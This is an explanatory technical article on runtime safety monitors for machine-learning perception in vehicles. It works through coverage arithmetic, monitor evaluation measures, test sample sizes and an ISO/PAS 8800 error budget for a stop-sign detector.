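# Runtime monitors for machine-learning perception and the division of permitted error rates

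## How a monitor is paired with a learned perception function

A runtime monitor checks another component while a system is operating and raises an alarm when it detects a probable error. Engineers of cars, aircraft, drones and robots pair such monitors with perception functions built by machine learning. These functions turn signals from a camera, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian ahead, a runway below or a stop sign on the right. They are called learned because their behaviour comes from training on example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

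A learned function still makes some errors after training and testing, so a safety analysis begins with a target failure rate, the highest rate it permits for the whole system. The learned function may fail more often than this target if the monitor catches enough of its failures in time. Calculating how many the monitor must catch is simple, but the quantities in the calculation are hard to measure, and engineers revise their figures as they learn more about the limits of both components.

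### Why a tested detector still errs

A car's stop-sign detector receives a camera image and returns either the position of a stop sign or the result that there is none. During training, an algorithm adjusted the internal parameters of a neural network until its outputs agreed with the labels on many example images, without anyone giving the network a definition of a stop sign. The network finds most signs that were not among the examples, but it may still miss one that is half hidden by a branch or stands against a low sun. Such a miss is a safety-related failure if the car could then cross the intersection without stopping. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* and count only misses as safety-related, not false detections.

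*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), gives four reasons why work before deployment is not enough. A learned function has no complete specification, only the examples it learns from. Its internal workings are hard to trace. Images vary in so many ways that nobody can validate the function over its whole operational design domain, the set of conditions (region, weather, speed and so on) under which the system has to work. And a network can give a wrong answer with a high confidence score, so the score alone is a poor warning. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) report training a network to recognise handwritten digits and then giving it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network named a digit with a stated probability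 of 0.95 or more.

Given the same image and internal state, the detector always returns the same answer, so its errors are not random in the way that the failure of a worn-out part is. For this reason, as Kläs and colleagues explain, safety standards traditionally set probability targets for random hardware faults but not for software. A probability still makes sense for the detector because nobody can predict which image it will receive next on the road, or whether it will fail on that image.

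*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) puts this into a formula for classifiers:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier errs on input x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x), the operational profile, describes how likely x is to be the next input. λ is the long-run share of failures when inputs are drawn independently, so it depends on driving conditions as well as on the software. If a detector fails on half of all snow-covered signs and on no others, its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 where snow covers 1 sign in 1,000, but rises to 1 in 100 where snow covers 1 sign in 50.

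### Four ways of combining the two components

A perception monitor in a car cannot check the detector's output against an independent record of which objects are really in front of the car, because no such record exists. This difficulty is less common in other kinds of runtime checking. A boiler controller, for example, can compare the measured pressure with a limit. Perception monitors therefore rely on indirect signs of error. Engineers use them in four basic arrangements, often combined in real systems: rejecting a suspect output, switching to a fallback, comparing channels, and requiring confirmation over several images.

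The simplest pairing is rejection, in which the monitor marks an output as untrustworthy and the rest of the system treats it as a missing answer. The monitor can base this decision on the output itself, for instance on the network's probability scores. Raw scores are often too high, as the clothing pictures show, but Cheng and colleagues describe a correction that divides the network's internal scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With a constant of 3 and a rejection threshold of 0.6, their digit network rejected a large part of the clothing pictures and kept its performance on digits.

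Other rejecting monitors observe the input. One common design uses a second network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary images. A large reconstruction error suggests that the new image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. A third kind of monitor observes the perception network's internal activations, the values that its artificial neurons take while it processes an image. Such a monitor can record which neurons in a layer were switched on for each training image, then raise an alarm when a new image's pattern differs from every recorded pattern by more than a set number of neurons.

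Ferreira and colleagues describe a drawback to each place where a monitor can observe a learned perception function. A monitor of inputs is independent of the function, so it is easy to develop separately, but it has no information about the function's particular weaknesses. Internal activations carry more information, but researchers have not settled which layer to observe. Monitors of output scores need little computation and detect unusual inputs fairly well, but they are worse at detecting the network's actual errors. This difference matters because the network may handle an unusual image correctly and make a serious error on an ordinary one. Developers can also train the learned function itself to reject inputs, but they must then retrain the whole function whenever the monitor changes.

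In the second arrangement, an alarm switches the system to a fallback, because a car that rejects an output must still act without it. The monitor may use any of the evidence just described. The one in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) takes the same inputs as the learned function and predicts the safety risk of that function's output. Kläs and colleagues list several possible reactions: switching to a less capable algorithm with proven safety, slowing down, asking the driver to take over, or performing a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a state of minimal risk. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) notes that where the learned function is known to be inadequate in part of the operating domain, switching to the backup at the right moment may become a separate safety requirement.

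Finding a good fallback is often harder than detecting the error. Ferreira and colleagues note that engineers can seldom build a simple controller without machine learning, since the vehicle still needs to locate pedestrians or lanes. In practice, the fallback is usually the human driver or the emergency brake. The driver may react too slowly, and braking to a standstill on a motorway creates a new danger.

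A monitor can check a perception function by comparing channels. A channel is a complete path from sensor to output that can do the task, or check it, without the other paths. The monitor observes a separate sensor, or at least the result of a separate computation. The survey describes a lidar that checks whether a camera network has divided the scene into plausible surfaces, and a second camera whose detections should match those of the first. If an object is detected in only one of the two nearly identical views, it has probably been missed in the other. Several networks can also process the same image and vote, but this multiplies the computing load, and a dirty lens affects them all. Comparison with a distance sensor works best for questions of geometry. A lidar can confirm that something stands by the road, but its distance measurements are little help in deciding whether a sign means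 "stop" or "yield". When two channels disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong, so the system has to react as if the more dangerous report were true or accept some risk.

In the fourth arrangement, the monitor checks a sequence of outputs over time. It accepts a detection only when several images confirm it, or raises an alarm when an object appears, vanishes and appears again. Physical objects do not flicker, so flickering points to an error. Confirmation is good at suppressing brief false detections but much weaker against persistent misses. Misses often persist because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

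### An alarm has to come in time

The car also keeps moving while the system confirms a detection. At 10 images per second, the rate that Cheng and colleagues use as a realistic example, a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between images. Suppose that an obstacle lies 20 metres ahead and that hard braking stops the car within 14 metres. A car that brakes at the first detection stops 6 metres short of the obstacle. If the system waits for five further images, the car travels about 7 metres before it starts braking, so it hits the obstacle even though the first detection was correct.

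In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) let a simulated car's monitor control the brakes for the last 2 seconds before each crash. They chose this interval based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to detect the hazard and the braking distance. An intervention counted as successful only if the car avoided the collision, so an alarm that came too late had the same value as no alarm.

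The time available also depends on the fallback. Switching to a second algorithm may take a fraction of a second, whereas a driver who was reading needs much longer to take over. A monitor can therefore be fast enough for one fallback and too slow for another.

### The residual failure rate

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) sets out four possible outcomes for each input when a working component is paired with a checker. The component's output can be correct or wrong, and in either case the checker can raise an alarm or stay silent. An alarm on a correct output is a false alarm.

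Coverage is the share of the component's failures that the monitor catches. Popov and Strigini count a failure as caught when the checker flags it. For a vehicle the useful definition is the stricter one of Terrosi and colleagues, who require that the intervention also averts the harm. The failures that remain then follow from a single multiplication:

residual failure rate = failure rate × (1 − coverage)

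If the target is at most 2 failures in 10,000 encounters with a stop sign, a detector that misses 1 sign in 1,000 fails five times as often as permitted. Adding a monitor that catches 80% of the misses reduces the failure rate to 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, which is exactly the target. A worse detector, which misses 1 sign in 500, meets the same target if the monitor catches 90% of the misses, since 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002.

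To meet the target, the monitor's coverage must be at least 1 − (target ÷ detector's failure rate). Halving the detector's failure rate allows the monitor to miss twice as large a share of failures, so a project can work on whichever component is easier to improve. When coverage is high, a small drop can greatly increase the residual failure rate. For example, a drop from 99% to 98% doubles it.

Some engineers would rely entirely on the monitor for safety. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes a design in which the monitor stops the learned component or substitutes a safe value. If the two are sufficiently independent, as the functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires, the learned component may count as not safety-related, and the monitor must meet the safety level that would otherwise have applied to the component. The learned function's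 failure rate would then be irrelevant to the safety argument. Kläs and colleagues doubt that this design often works, because engineers can rarely remove the learned component from the safety-critical path altogether. The arithmetic supports their doubt. Unless the monitor's coverage is close to 100%, the overall failure rate still depends on the learned function's failure rate, and a monitor good enough to make that contribution negligible would have to solve much of the perception problem itself.

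The miss rate and the coverage must refer to the same events. A miss rate per image cannot be combined with a coverage per encounter, because the car takes many images of each sign. Coverage also depends on both the learned function and the monitor, so retraining the function can change it.

The formula does not limit false alarms. A monitor that raises an alarm on every image has 100% coverage, but the car would never move. False alarms are a serious problem even for good monitors, because correct outputs far outnumber failures. In a million encounters, the detector with 1 miss in 1,000 produces 1,000 misses. A monitor with 80% coverage that also raises an alarm on 1% of correct outputs would catch 800 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, more than twelve for every justified one. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but usually reduces coverage too.

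### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that keep benefit and price apart. They start from two scores for what happens after each output of the learned function: a safety return, which is low if the output leads to danger, and a mission return, which is low if the system fails to make progress. Averaged over the inputs that the system meets in operation,

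- safety gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it;
- residual hazard is the safety return of a perfect perception function minus that of the monitored one;
- availability cost is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

For a classifier, whose answers are either right or wrong, the simplest scoring sets the safety return to 0 for an error without an alarm and 1 otherwise, and the mission return to 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. The three measures are then shares of all images. In the following invented example, a classifier misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images.

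| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Classifier right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The safety gain is 40 in 1,000, or 0.040. The residual hazard is 0.010, and the availability cost is 0.095. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.050, the classifier's error rate without a monitor. Coverage is 40 out of 50 errors, or 80%, so the formula from the previous section gives the same residual hazard, 0.050 × 0.2 = 0.010. The false-alarm rate is 95 out of 950 correct outputs, or 10%.

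This scoring treats every caught error as harmless, which assumes that the fallback works, and it gives every error the same weight. Guerin and colleagues point out that misclassifying a speed limit of 30 as 20 does less harm than misclassifying a stop sign as a speed limit of 30.

Their experiments show why all three figures are needed to judge a monitor, because the safety gain alone would have hidden how many correct answers were rejected. They tested two simple monitors on a classifier of small photographs, using a test set that included images with altered lighting. The first monitor, which used features from a separate reconstruction network, had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304. It caught 57% of the errors but also rejected 45% of the correct answers. The second, which used the classifier's own internal features, scored 0.074, 0.251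 and 0.154 on the same measures. It caught 23% of the errors and rejected 23% of the correct answers, no better than raising alarms at random. The experiment was meant to demonstrate the measures, not to build a good monitor.

A second experiment evaluated a monitor by both detection errors and accidents. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and an emergency brake acted on the output of a pedestrian detector. The monitor checked the contrast of the images and the consistency of detections from one image to the next, and stopped the car when either looked wrong. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors while lowering availability by 0.065. Without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15% of the scenarios. When it controlled the car, it prevented only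 half of these accidents, and availability fell by 80%. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, since the first alarm ended the drive and every later image counted as standing still. But an emergency stop does interrupt a journey, and the number of false alarms per image does not measure how long the interruption lasts.

A false alarm can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues evaluated a monitor for emergency drone landings that rejects landing zones that appear to contain roads or buildings. The safety gain was 0.805 when they scored each candidate zone separately, but 0.108 when they scored the zone the drone finally selected, because rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with a worse one. Similarly, a car that brakes hard for no reason risks being hit from behind.

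### How much testing a target requires

Engineers need test evidence to claim that a pair meets its target. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, they need enough trials to make this chance 5% or less. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n must be at least about 3 ÷ p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the special case, for tests with no failures, of the binomial confidence bound that Kläs and colleagues use to evaluate test results.

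For the target of 2 in 10,000, the rule requires 3 ÷ 0.0002 = 15,000 encounters with no uncaught failures. One uncaught failure raises the requirement to about 23,700. The trials must be independent and resemble real operation. Fifteen thousand consecutive images from one drive do not qualify, since they may show only a few dozen signs. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) also identifies the need for a large number of samples and a test set that represents operation when assessing learned classifiers.

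The product formula seems to allow far fewer trials, because the detector and the monitor can be tested separately instead of as a pair. Testing the detector for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a miss. Testing the monitor for 80% coverage permits a miss rate of 0.2, so by the rule of three it takes about 15 detector failures, all of which the monitor must catch. The total is 3,015 trials instead of 15,000. In general, the separate tests need 3 ÷ p + 3 ÷ m trials, where p is the detector's permitted failure rate and m is the monitor's permitted value of 1 − coverage, while the joint test needs 3 ÷ (p × m). The difference grows quickly as the target becomes stricter. With p at 1 in 10,000 and m at 1 in 100, the separate tests need 30,300 trials and the joint test needs 3 million.

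A small part of the saving comes from a lower combined confidence level. Two separate statements at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% for both together, so a fair comparison needs somewhat more trials in each test. The larger part depends on where the 15 failures come from. A test of 3,000 trials without a miss provides none. If the detector fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting 15 real failures takes about 15,000 encounters, as many as the joint test that the method was meant to avoid.

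Estimating the two separately therefore saves effort only if engineers obtain the failures elsewhere, from simulation, deliberately damaged images or an older version of the detector. Terrosi and colleagues call the saving illusory, since coverage depends on which failures the monitored component produces. Popov and Strigini describe a case in which artificial failures give a usable estimate of coverage. Exposing a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service, with the same mix of particles, makes faults more frequent without changing their kind. Design errors offer no such assurance, and in principle the coverage in operation could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, although Popov and Strigini consider the extremes unlikely. Anyone who multiplies the two estimates has to show that the artificial failures are no easier for the monitor to detect than the real ones.

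## Dividing the permitted failure rate of a stop-sign detector

A safety analysis of the whole vehicle sets how often the car may overlook a stop sign. Engineers then have to turn that rate into requirements they can test on a detector, and decide how much of it to reserve for errors from other causes.

The car industry's main guidance for this work is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2024 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that can later become a full standard. It extends two older standards to AI components. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no permitted failure rates because ISO considered the applications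 too varied, and the technology too changeable, for detailed requirements. Each project must instead write its own assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### From misses per 1,000 miles to a share of frames

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British Standards Institution (BSI), applies the specification to a camera-based sign detector. The detector draws a box around each object in a video frame and assigns the box a sign type. A database combines these results with information from other channels, and a decision component uses the database to control the car.

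The derivation starts with the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs it is likely to meet over that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but if 1 miss per 1,000 miles were acceptable and the vehicle met 500 stop signs over that distance, the permitted miss rate would be 0.002 per sign. If it met only 50, the same tolerance would permit a rate of 0.02. The requirement for the detector therefore depends on where the vehicle drives.

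The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the decision component has several chances to register it. The system architect specifies how many detections the car needs before it can respond safely. The architect also uses the car's top speed and its braking performance on a bad road to calculate how far away the sign must be at that point. The first safety requirement is therefore that the detector must find a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.

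This requirement permits 5 misses in 100 frames, 25 times the illustrative rate of 0.002 per sign. Confirmation over several images can reduce the rate of missed signs to that level, but only if the misses are spread across many signs. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, during which a camera taking 10 images per second records 58 frames. A detector that finds every sign in 55 of the 58 frames satisfies the requirement almost exactly, and a car using it would stop at every sign. A detector that finds 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and the twentieth in none also satisfies the requirement, but a car using it would miss 50 signs in 1,000. A test of the 95% requirement therefore has to record how the misses are distributed across signs as well as their total.

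The detector must also report no stop sign in at least 99% of the frames that contain none, because a car that stops without reason may be hit from behind. At 10 frames per second, the permitted 1% amounts to one false detection every 10 seconds on average, so the car cannot brake on the evidence of a single frame. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because otherwise the car might obey a sign meant for traffic on an exit road.

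Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, that developers can use during training. It reflects how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. The use case requires a score of at least 0.90 for stop signs in all specified combinations of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Developers must justify that this threshold satisfies the original requirements, which it does not guarantee. A detector that finds only 90% of the signs can score 0.90 if all its detections are correct, but the first requirement is to find 95%.

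The amount of data also limits what a test can prove. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, and reserves 20% of each class for internal testing. If the classes were equally large, about 240 test images would show stop signs. By the rule of three, if the detector misses none of 240 independent images, its miss rate is at most 0.0125 with 95% confidence. This bound is low enough for the 95% requirement but about six times too high to establish a rate of 0.002.

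### When the detector falls short

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the first set of requirements is provisional. Hawkins explains that developers must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only part of its input space (the range of inputs it is specified to handle). The developers also describe the conditions that trigger the known weaknesses. The vehicle team can change the requirements, narrow the input space or add a measure elsewhere in the architecture, such as a monitor or a second channel. The developers then train, test and report again.

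For example, the testers simulated fog by adding artificial haze of increasing strength to images, and the selected model kept its score of 0.90 up to a strength of 0.5 on their scale. If the car is supposed to drive in thicker fog, the model fails the robustness requirement. The developers can collect or generate more foggy images and retrain. The preprocessing stage can reject images that are too poor and trigger a safe state, which makes it a simple input monitor. Or the vehicle team can restrict the car to a certain level of fog, which is Hawkins's example of renegotiation. The use case goes through this loop only once, whereas a real project would repeat it many times and might revise its thresholds.

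The loop continues after the car goes on sale. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends deriving safety requirements partly from insufficiencies that appear in operation. A new sign design that the detector often misses could lead to a new requirement, even if the original analysis was correct for the signs then in use.

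ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the vehicle's hazard analysis to the older standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification therefore assumes someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, which is the hardest step. The paper argues that the older standards do not provide this conversion for level 3 systems, which drive the car under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when those conditions end. The BSI example illustrates the objection, since its derivation starts from a tolerated number of misses but gives no value for that number.

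### A target of 0.002 and a test of 100,000 images

Kläs and colleagues also assume that a target exists, and explain how to divide it. Their example is a stop-sign detector that judges single images. When an image shows a stop sign, the probability that the detector misses it without giving a warning must not exceed 0.002. They require 99.99% confidence in the statistical evidence. The numbers are illustrative.

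The complete budget can be written as

residual failure rate = p_out × (1 − c_out) + (1 − p_out) × p_fail × (1 − c)

- p_out is the share of images from outside the operational design domain.
- c_out is the share of those images that a check recognises as outside.
- p_fail is the detector's miss rate inside the domain.
- c is the monitor's coverage of these misses.

The first product covers operation outside the domain, where the calculation assumes that the detector always fails. The second, for the remaining images, is the failure rate times the share of failures that go uncaught. The equation in Kläs and colleagues' paper omits the factor (1 − p_out) where it subtracts the caught misses. With their numbers, this changes the result by about 3 in 10 million.

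In the simplest case, the car never leaves its domain and has no monitor, so the detector may use the whole permitted failure rate of 0.002. The developers test it on 100,000 images of stop signs. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 0.002 would miss 200 of them on average, but it could miss fewer in a particular test by luck. To rule out luck with 99.99% confidence, the developers may accept the detector only if it misses fewer than 149. At 95% confidence, they could accept about 176 misses.

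A smaller test can satisfy the target if the detector makes no errors in it. At 99.99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 9.2, so about 4,600 images without a miss are enough. Both figures assume independent images, not many frames of the same signs.

### Operation outside the domain

The domain in the example is public streets in Germany. A car may leave it by crossing into France. It may also leave the domain while still in Germany, if the authorities redesign a sign or new kinds of buildings and vehicles change the look of the streets. Kläs and colleagues estimate p_out from records of where a fleet has driven, from recorded images and from how often signs have changed in the past. Experts must add their own judgement and choose a pessimistic value. In the example, p_out is 0.0005, or 1 image in 2,000.

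Nobody can test the detector on a representative sample of images from outside the domain, so the budget is based on the worst case, in which the detector fails on every such image. These failures use up 0.0005 of the 0.002 target. The detector's permitted failure rate inside the domain falls to (0.002 − 0.0005) ÷ (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015, and the permitted number of misses in the test falls to about 105.

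The assumption is very pessimistic for some of these images. French stop signs are also red octagons with the word "STOP", and a detector trained in Germany would probably find most of them. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. But the developers would need evidence to use a lower failure probability. They could collect it for French roads, but then they might as well add France to the domain.

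The estimate of p_out also grows with time, since streets and signs continue to change after the test. If it reaches 0.001, the share of a detector without a monitor drops to 0.001, and at 0.002 nothing remains. A detector approved with a miss rate of 0.0015 can therefore exceed the budget a few years later even if its software has not changed. Such a budget needs a date on which the developers recheck the estimate.

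### Why 85 catches out of 200 count as 30%

Adding a monitor that flags doubtful outputs raises the detector's permitted miss rate. To measure the monitor's coverage, the developers need a sample of misses. At a miss rate of about 0.002, the detector misses about 200 signs in 100,000 images, and in the example the monitor flags 85 of these misses.

The observed coverage is 85 ÷ 200, or 42.5%, but the budget uses 30% because it requires a value that the true coverage exceeds with 99.99% confidence. If the true coverage were 30%, the monitor would catch 60 of 200 misses on average, and it would catch 85 or more in only about 1 test in 10,000. That result would be even less likely if the true coverage were lower, so 30% is the lower bound at the chosen confidence level.

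Most of the loss comes from the small number of misses, because only the 200 missed images out of 100,000 provide information about coverage. With 2,000 misses and the same observed share, the developers could claim about 38%, but a detector this good would need a million images to produce that many misses. With the original 200 misses, they could claim about 37% if they lowered the confidence level to 95%.

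With c at 30%, the detector's permitted miss rate rises to 0.0015 ÷ (0.9995 × 0.70), or about 0.0021. This increase more than makes up for the 0.0005 used by operation outside the domain. The developers may now accept about 160 misses in the test. However, any improvement in the detector makes the monitor harder to evaluate, because it leaves fewer misses on which to test it. With 160 misses instead of 200, the same observed share of 42.5% would support a coverage of about 29%.

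The bounds on the miss rate and the coverage each hold with 99.99% confidence, so the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 99.98%. If p_out, c_out and the label-error rate discussed below also have bounds at 99.99% confidence, the guarantee for all five is 99.95%. To restore 99.99% overall, the developers must raise the confidence level of each bound to 99.998%, which reduces the usable coverage from about 30% to 29%.

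That loss of confidence is small because the individual confidence levels were so strict. Five bounds at the usual 95% would together guarantee only 75%. A more serious weakness is that p_out rests partly on expert judgement. A confidence bound for the miss rate can be calculated by counting images, but nobody can verify that an expert's pessimistic estimate is right in 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

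### A location check and the price of a narrower domain

A satellite-positioning receiver can show whether the car is in Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that driving abroad accounts for half of the images outside the domain, and that the receiver detects it in at least 99% of cases, so c_out = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Images from outside the domain now take up only 0.0005 × 0.505, or about 0.00025, of the 0.002 target. The detector's permitted miss rate rises to about 0.0025, which is higher than the target because the monitor catches some of the misses.

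The same calculation applies to the fog limit in the BSI example. The car can still enter heavy fog after it is excluded from the domain, and every image taken there then counts as a failure unless a fog monitor recognises it in time. Suppose that 1% of stop signs appear in heavy fog and that the detector misses 5% of these. While heavy fog belongs to the domain, it contributes 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, to the failure rate. Once it is excluded, it contributes 0.01 × (1 − c_out), where c_out is the share of foggy images that the monitor recognises in time. Excluding heavy fog therefore reduces the calculated failure rate only if c_out exceeds 95%. If the monitor recognises 90%, the contribution doubles to 0.001.

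In general, excluding a condition from the domain helps only if the monitor recognises a larger share of the excluded images than the detector would have handled correctly. Developers can measure both shares for fog because they can collect images of it.

Staying within the budget is only one of the two lines of argument that Kläs and colleagues propose. The other requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so developers who could cheaply reduce the miss rate from 0.0025 to 0.0015 would have to do so even if the budget permitted the higher rate.

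### Errors in the test labels

All these test results depend on correct labels. If a stop sign is labeled "yield" and the detector also reports a yield sign, the test counts the answer as correct, even though the car would have driven through the stop sign. Kläs and colleagues assume that 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a rate that developers can estimate by having several people label the same images. They also assume the worst case, in which every wrong label causes the test to overlook a miss, so the true miss rate can be up to 0.001 higher than the measured one.

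They do not assume that the detector fails equally often on correctly and incorrectly labelled images. Dirty or half-hidden signs are difficult for both people and the network, so label errors and misses tend to occur in the same images.

The correction subtracts 0.001 from each permitted rate. The table below lists the rates Kläs and colleagues calculate. They state the number of misses only for the first row. The numbers in the other rows are approximate and come from the binomial bound.

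| Items in the budget | Permitted miss rate | Permitted misses in 100,000 images | Miss rate after label errors | Misses after label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.0020 | fewer than 149 | 0.0010 | fewer than 64 |
| With operation outside the domain | 0.0015 | about 105 | 0.0005 | about 25 |
| With the monitor | 0.0021 | about 160 | 0.0011 | about 75 |
| With the location check | 0.0025 | about 190 | 0.0015 | about 105 |

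Label errors are the largest deduction in the example, twice the deduction for operation outside the domain. Checking labels may therefore be the easiest improvement. If the developers halved the label-error rate, the detector's permitted failure rate would rise by 0.0005, more than the location check adds.

The last two rows apply the monitor's 30% coverage to misses hidden by wrong labels, although that figure was measured only on misses that the test recognised. Nobody has measured whether the monitor catches any of the hidden misses. They may be harder to catch, since they come from images that even people misjudged. If the monitor caught none of them, a detector with a measured miss rate of 0.0015 would have a residual failure rate of 0.0023, above the target of 0.002. Meeting the target would then require a measured miss rate of about 0.0011 in the last row. This stricter calculation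 would be safer unless the developers correct a sample of the labels and test the monitor on the misses that appear.

### Coverage of the unknown

The location check covers only half of the images from outside the domain. An out-of-distribution detector might recognise some of the others, such as redesigned signs. Kläs and colleagues recommend using one but assign it no coverage in the budget, because they think no figure would be defensible. Developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on images from inside the domain and compare two detectors on the same collection of strange images. But they have no representative sample of images from outside the domain, so they cannot say what share of those images a detector would catch.

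The percentage measured on a test collection depends on what the collection contains. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of clothing pictures as unfamiliar, but only 20% of foreign road signs. Its coverage on an equal mixture is about 60%, and a tester can obtain any result between 20% and 99% by changing the mixture. Clothing is easy to recognise as unfamiliar and irrelevant to a car, while an unfamiliar sign may differ from a familiar one in only a few details. Hodge and colleagues describe this as a gap between meaning and features, since objects with different meanings can have similar shapes and textures.

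Learning theory supports part of the argument. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably in several general settings, though some of the conditions for these results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which additional assumptions make the task possible. In its model, an algorithm sees samples only from the familiar distribution and must later separate them from samples of an unknown one. Assuming that the two distributions never produce the same input is not enough, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite set of samples.

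The task becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Developers can know in advance how many samples the algorithm needs only if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work well because real data and common test collections have such properties. For a safety budget, the theorem removes the need for a coverage figure from a sample of unfamiliar signs, but the developers must instead show that all unfamiliar signs are far enough from the familiar ones, and they lack the samples for that too.

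Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging monitors by the wrong predictions they discard, whether or not the input was unusual. Very good results at finding unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on that task does not show which one is best at finding errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same criterion and notes that the training data itself usually contains images that the classifier gets wrong. Inside the domain, the share of wrong predictions that the monitor discards is the coverage c already in the budget. The criterion does not supply c_out, because a representative sample of errors outside the domain is as hard to obtain as a representative sample of inputs there.

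The budget entry that a detector affects depends on whether the sign lies inside the domain, as the examples from Hodge and colleagues show. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car developed for Europe and belongs to p_out. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the domain, although it may be just as unfamiliar to the network. If an out-of-distribution detector flags the rare sign and prevents a miss, the catch counts towards c, and a test inside the domain can measure this part of the detector's benefit.

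A manufacturer could also obtain a limited figure for c_out by recording every stop sign that a test fleet passes in a year, having people pick out the images from outside the domain, and counting how many of these the detector flagged. Excluding driving abroad, such images make up 0.00025 of the total in the example, so 352,000 independent encounters would provide about 88. If the detector had flagged all 88, its coverage would be at least 90% with 99.99% confidence.

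This figure would describe only the past year, so it would not cover a sign introduced afterwards. The people who sort the images might also overlook changes they did not know to look for. But Kläs and colleagues accept an estimate of p_out that comes from the same kind of fleet data, includes expert judgement and becomes outdated in the same way. If that estimate is good enough for the budget, a coverage figure with an expiry date should be too. Their objection is convincing against percentages from a collection of test images, but less so against sampling in real operation.

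The dispute has little effect on the result in this example, because even perfect recognition of images outside the domain would raise the permitted miss rate only from 0.0025 to 0.0029. The dispute matters much more when p_out is large. If 1 image in 100 came from outside the domain, c_out would have to exceed 80% to leave the detector any share of the target. Without a defensible coverage figure, the developers would have to widen the domain or find measurable checks for the main causes.

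*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) questions how anyone can know that an out-of-distribution detector works with a specified accuracy, and argues that test sets are an ineffective way to evaluate any computer-vision system. If this is right, the rest of the budget is also in doubt, since the detector's own miss rate is as uncertain as the coverage. Kläs and colleagues require test images that represent the domain, but their equation has no term for an unrepresentative sample, and they leave biased and incomplete data sets to future work.

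### Later work and the revision of ISO/PAS 8800

*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents software for one part of the argument, the quality of the test data. The software works inside the programming notebooks that data scientists already use and guides them through the evidence. The example is again a collection of traffic-sign images. A statistical method identifies labels that are probably wrong, and people check and correct them. Correcting the labels would reduce the largest deduction in the stop-sign budget, but the paper does not calculate a new budget or test the equation on a real vehicle.

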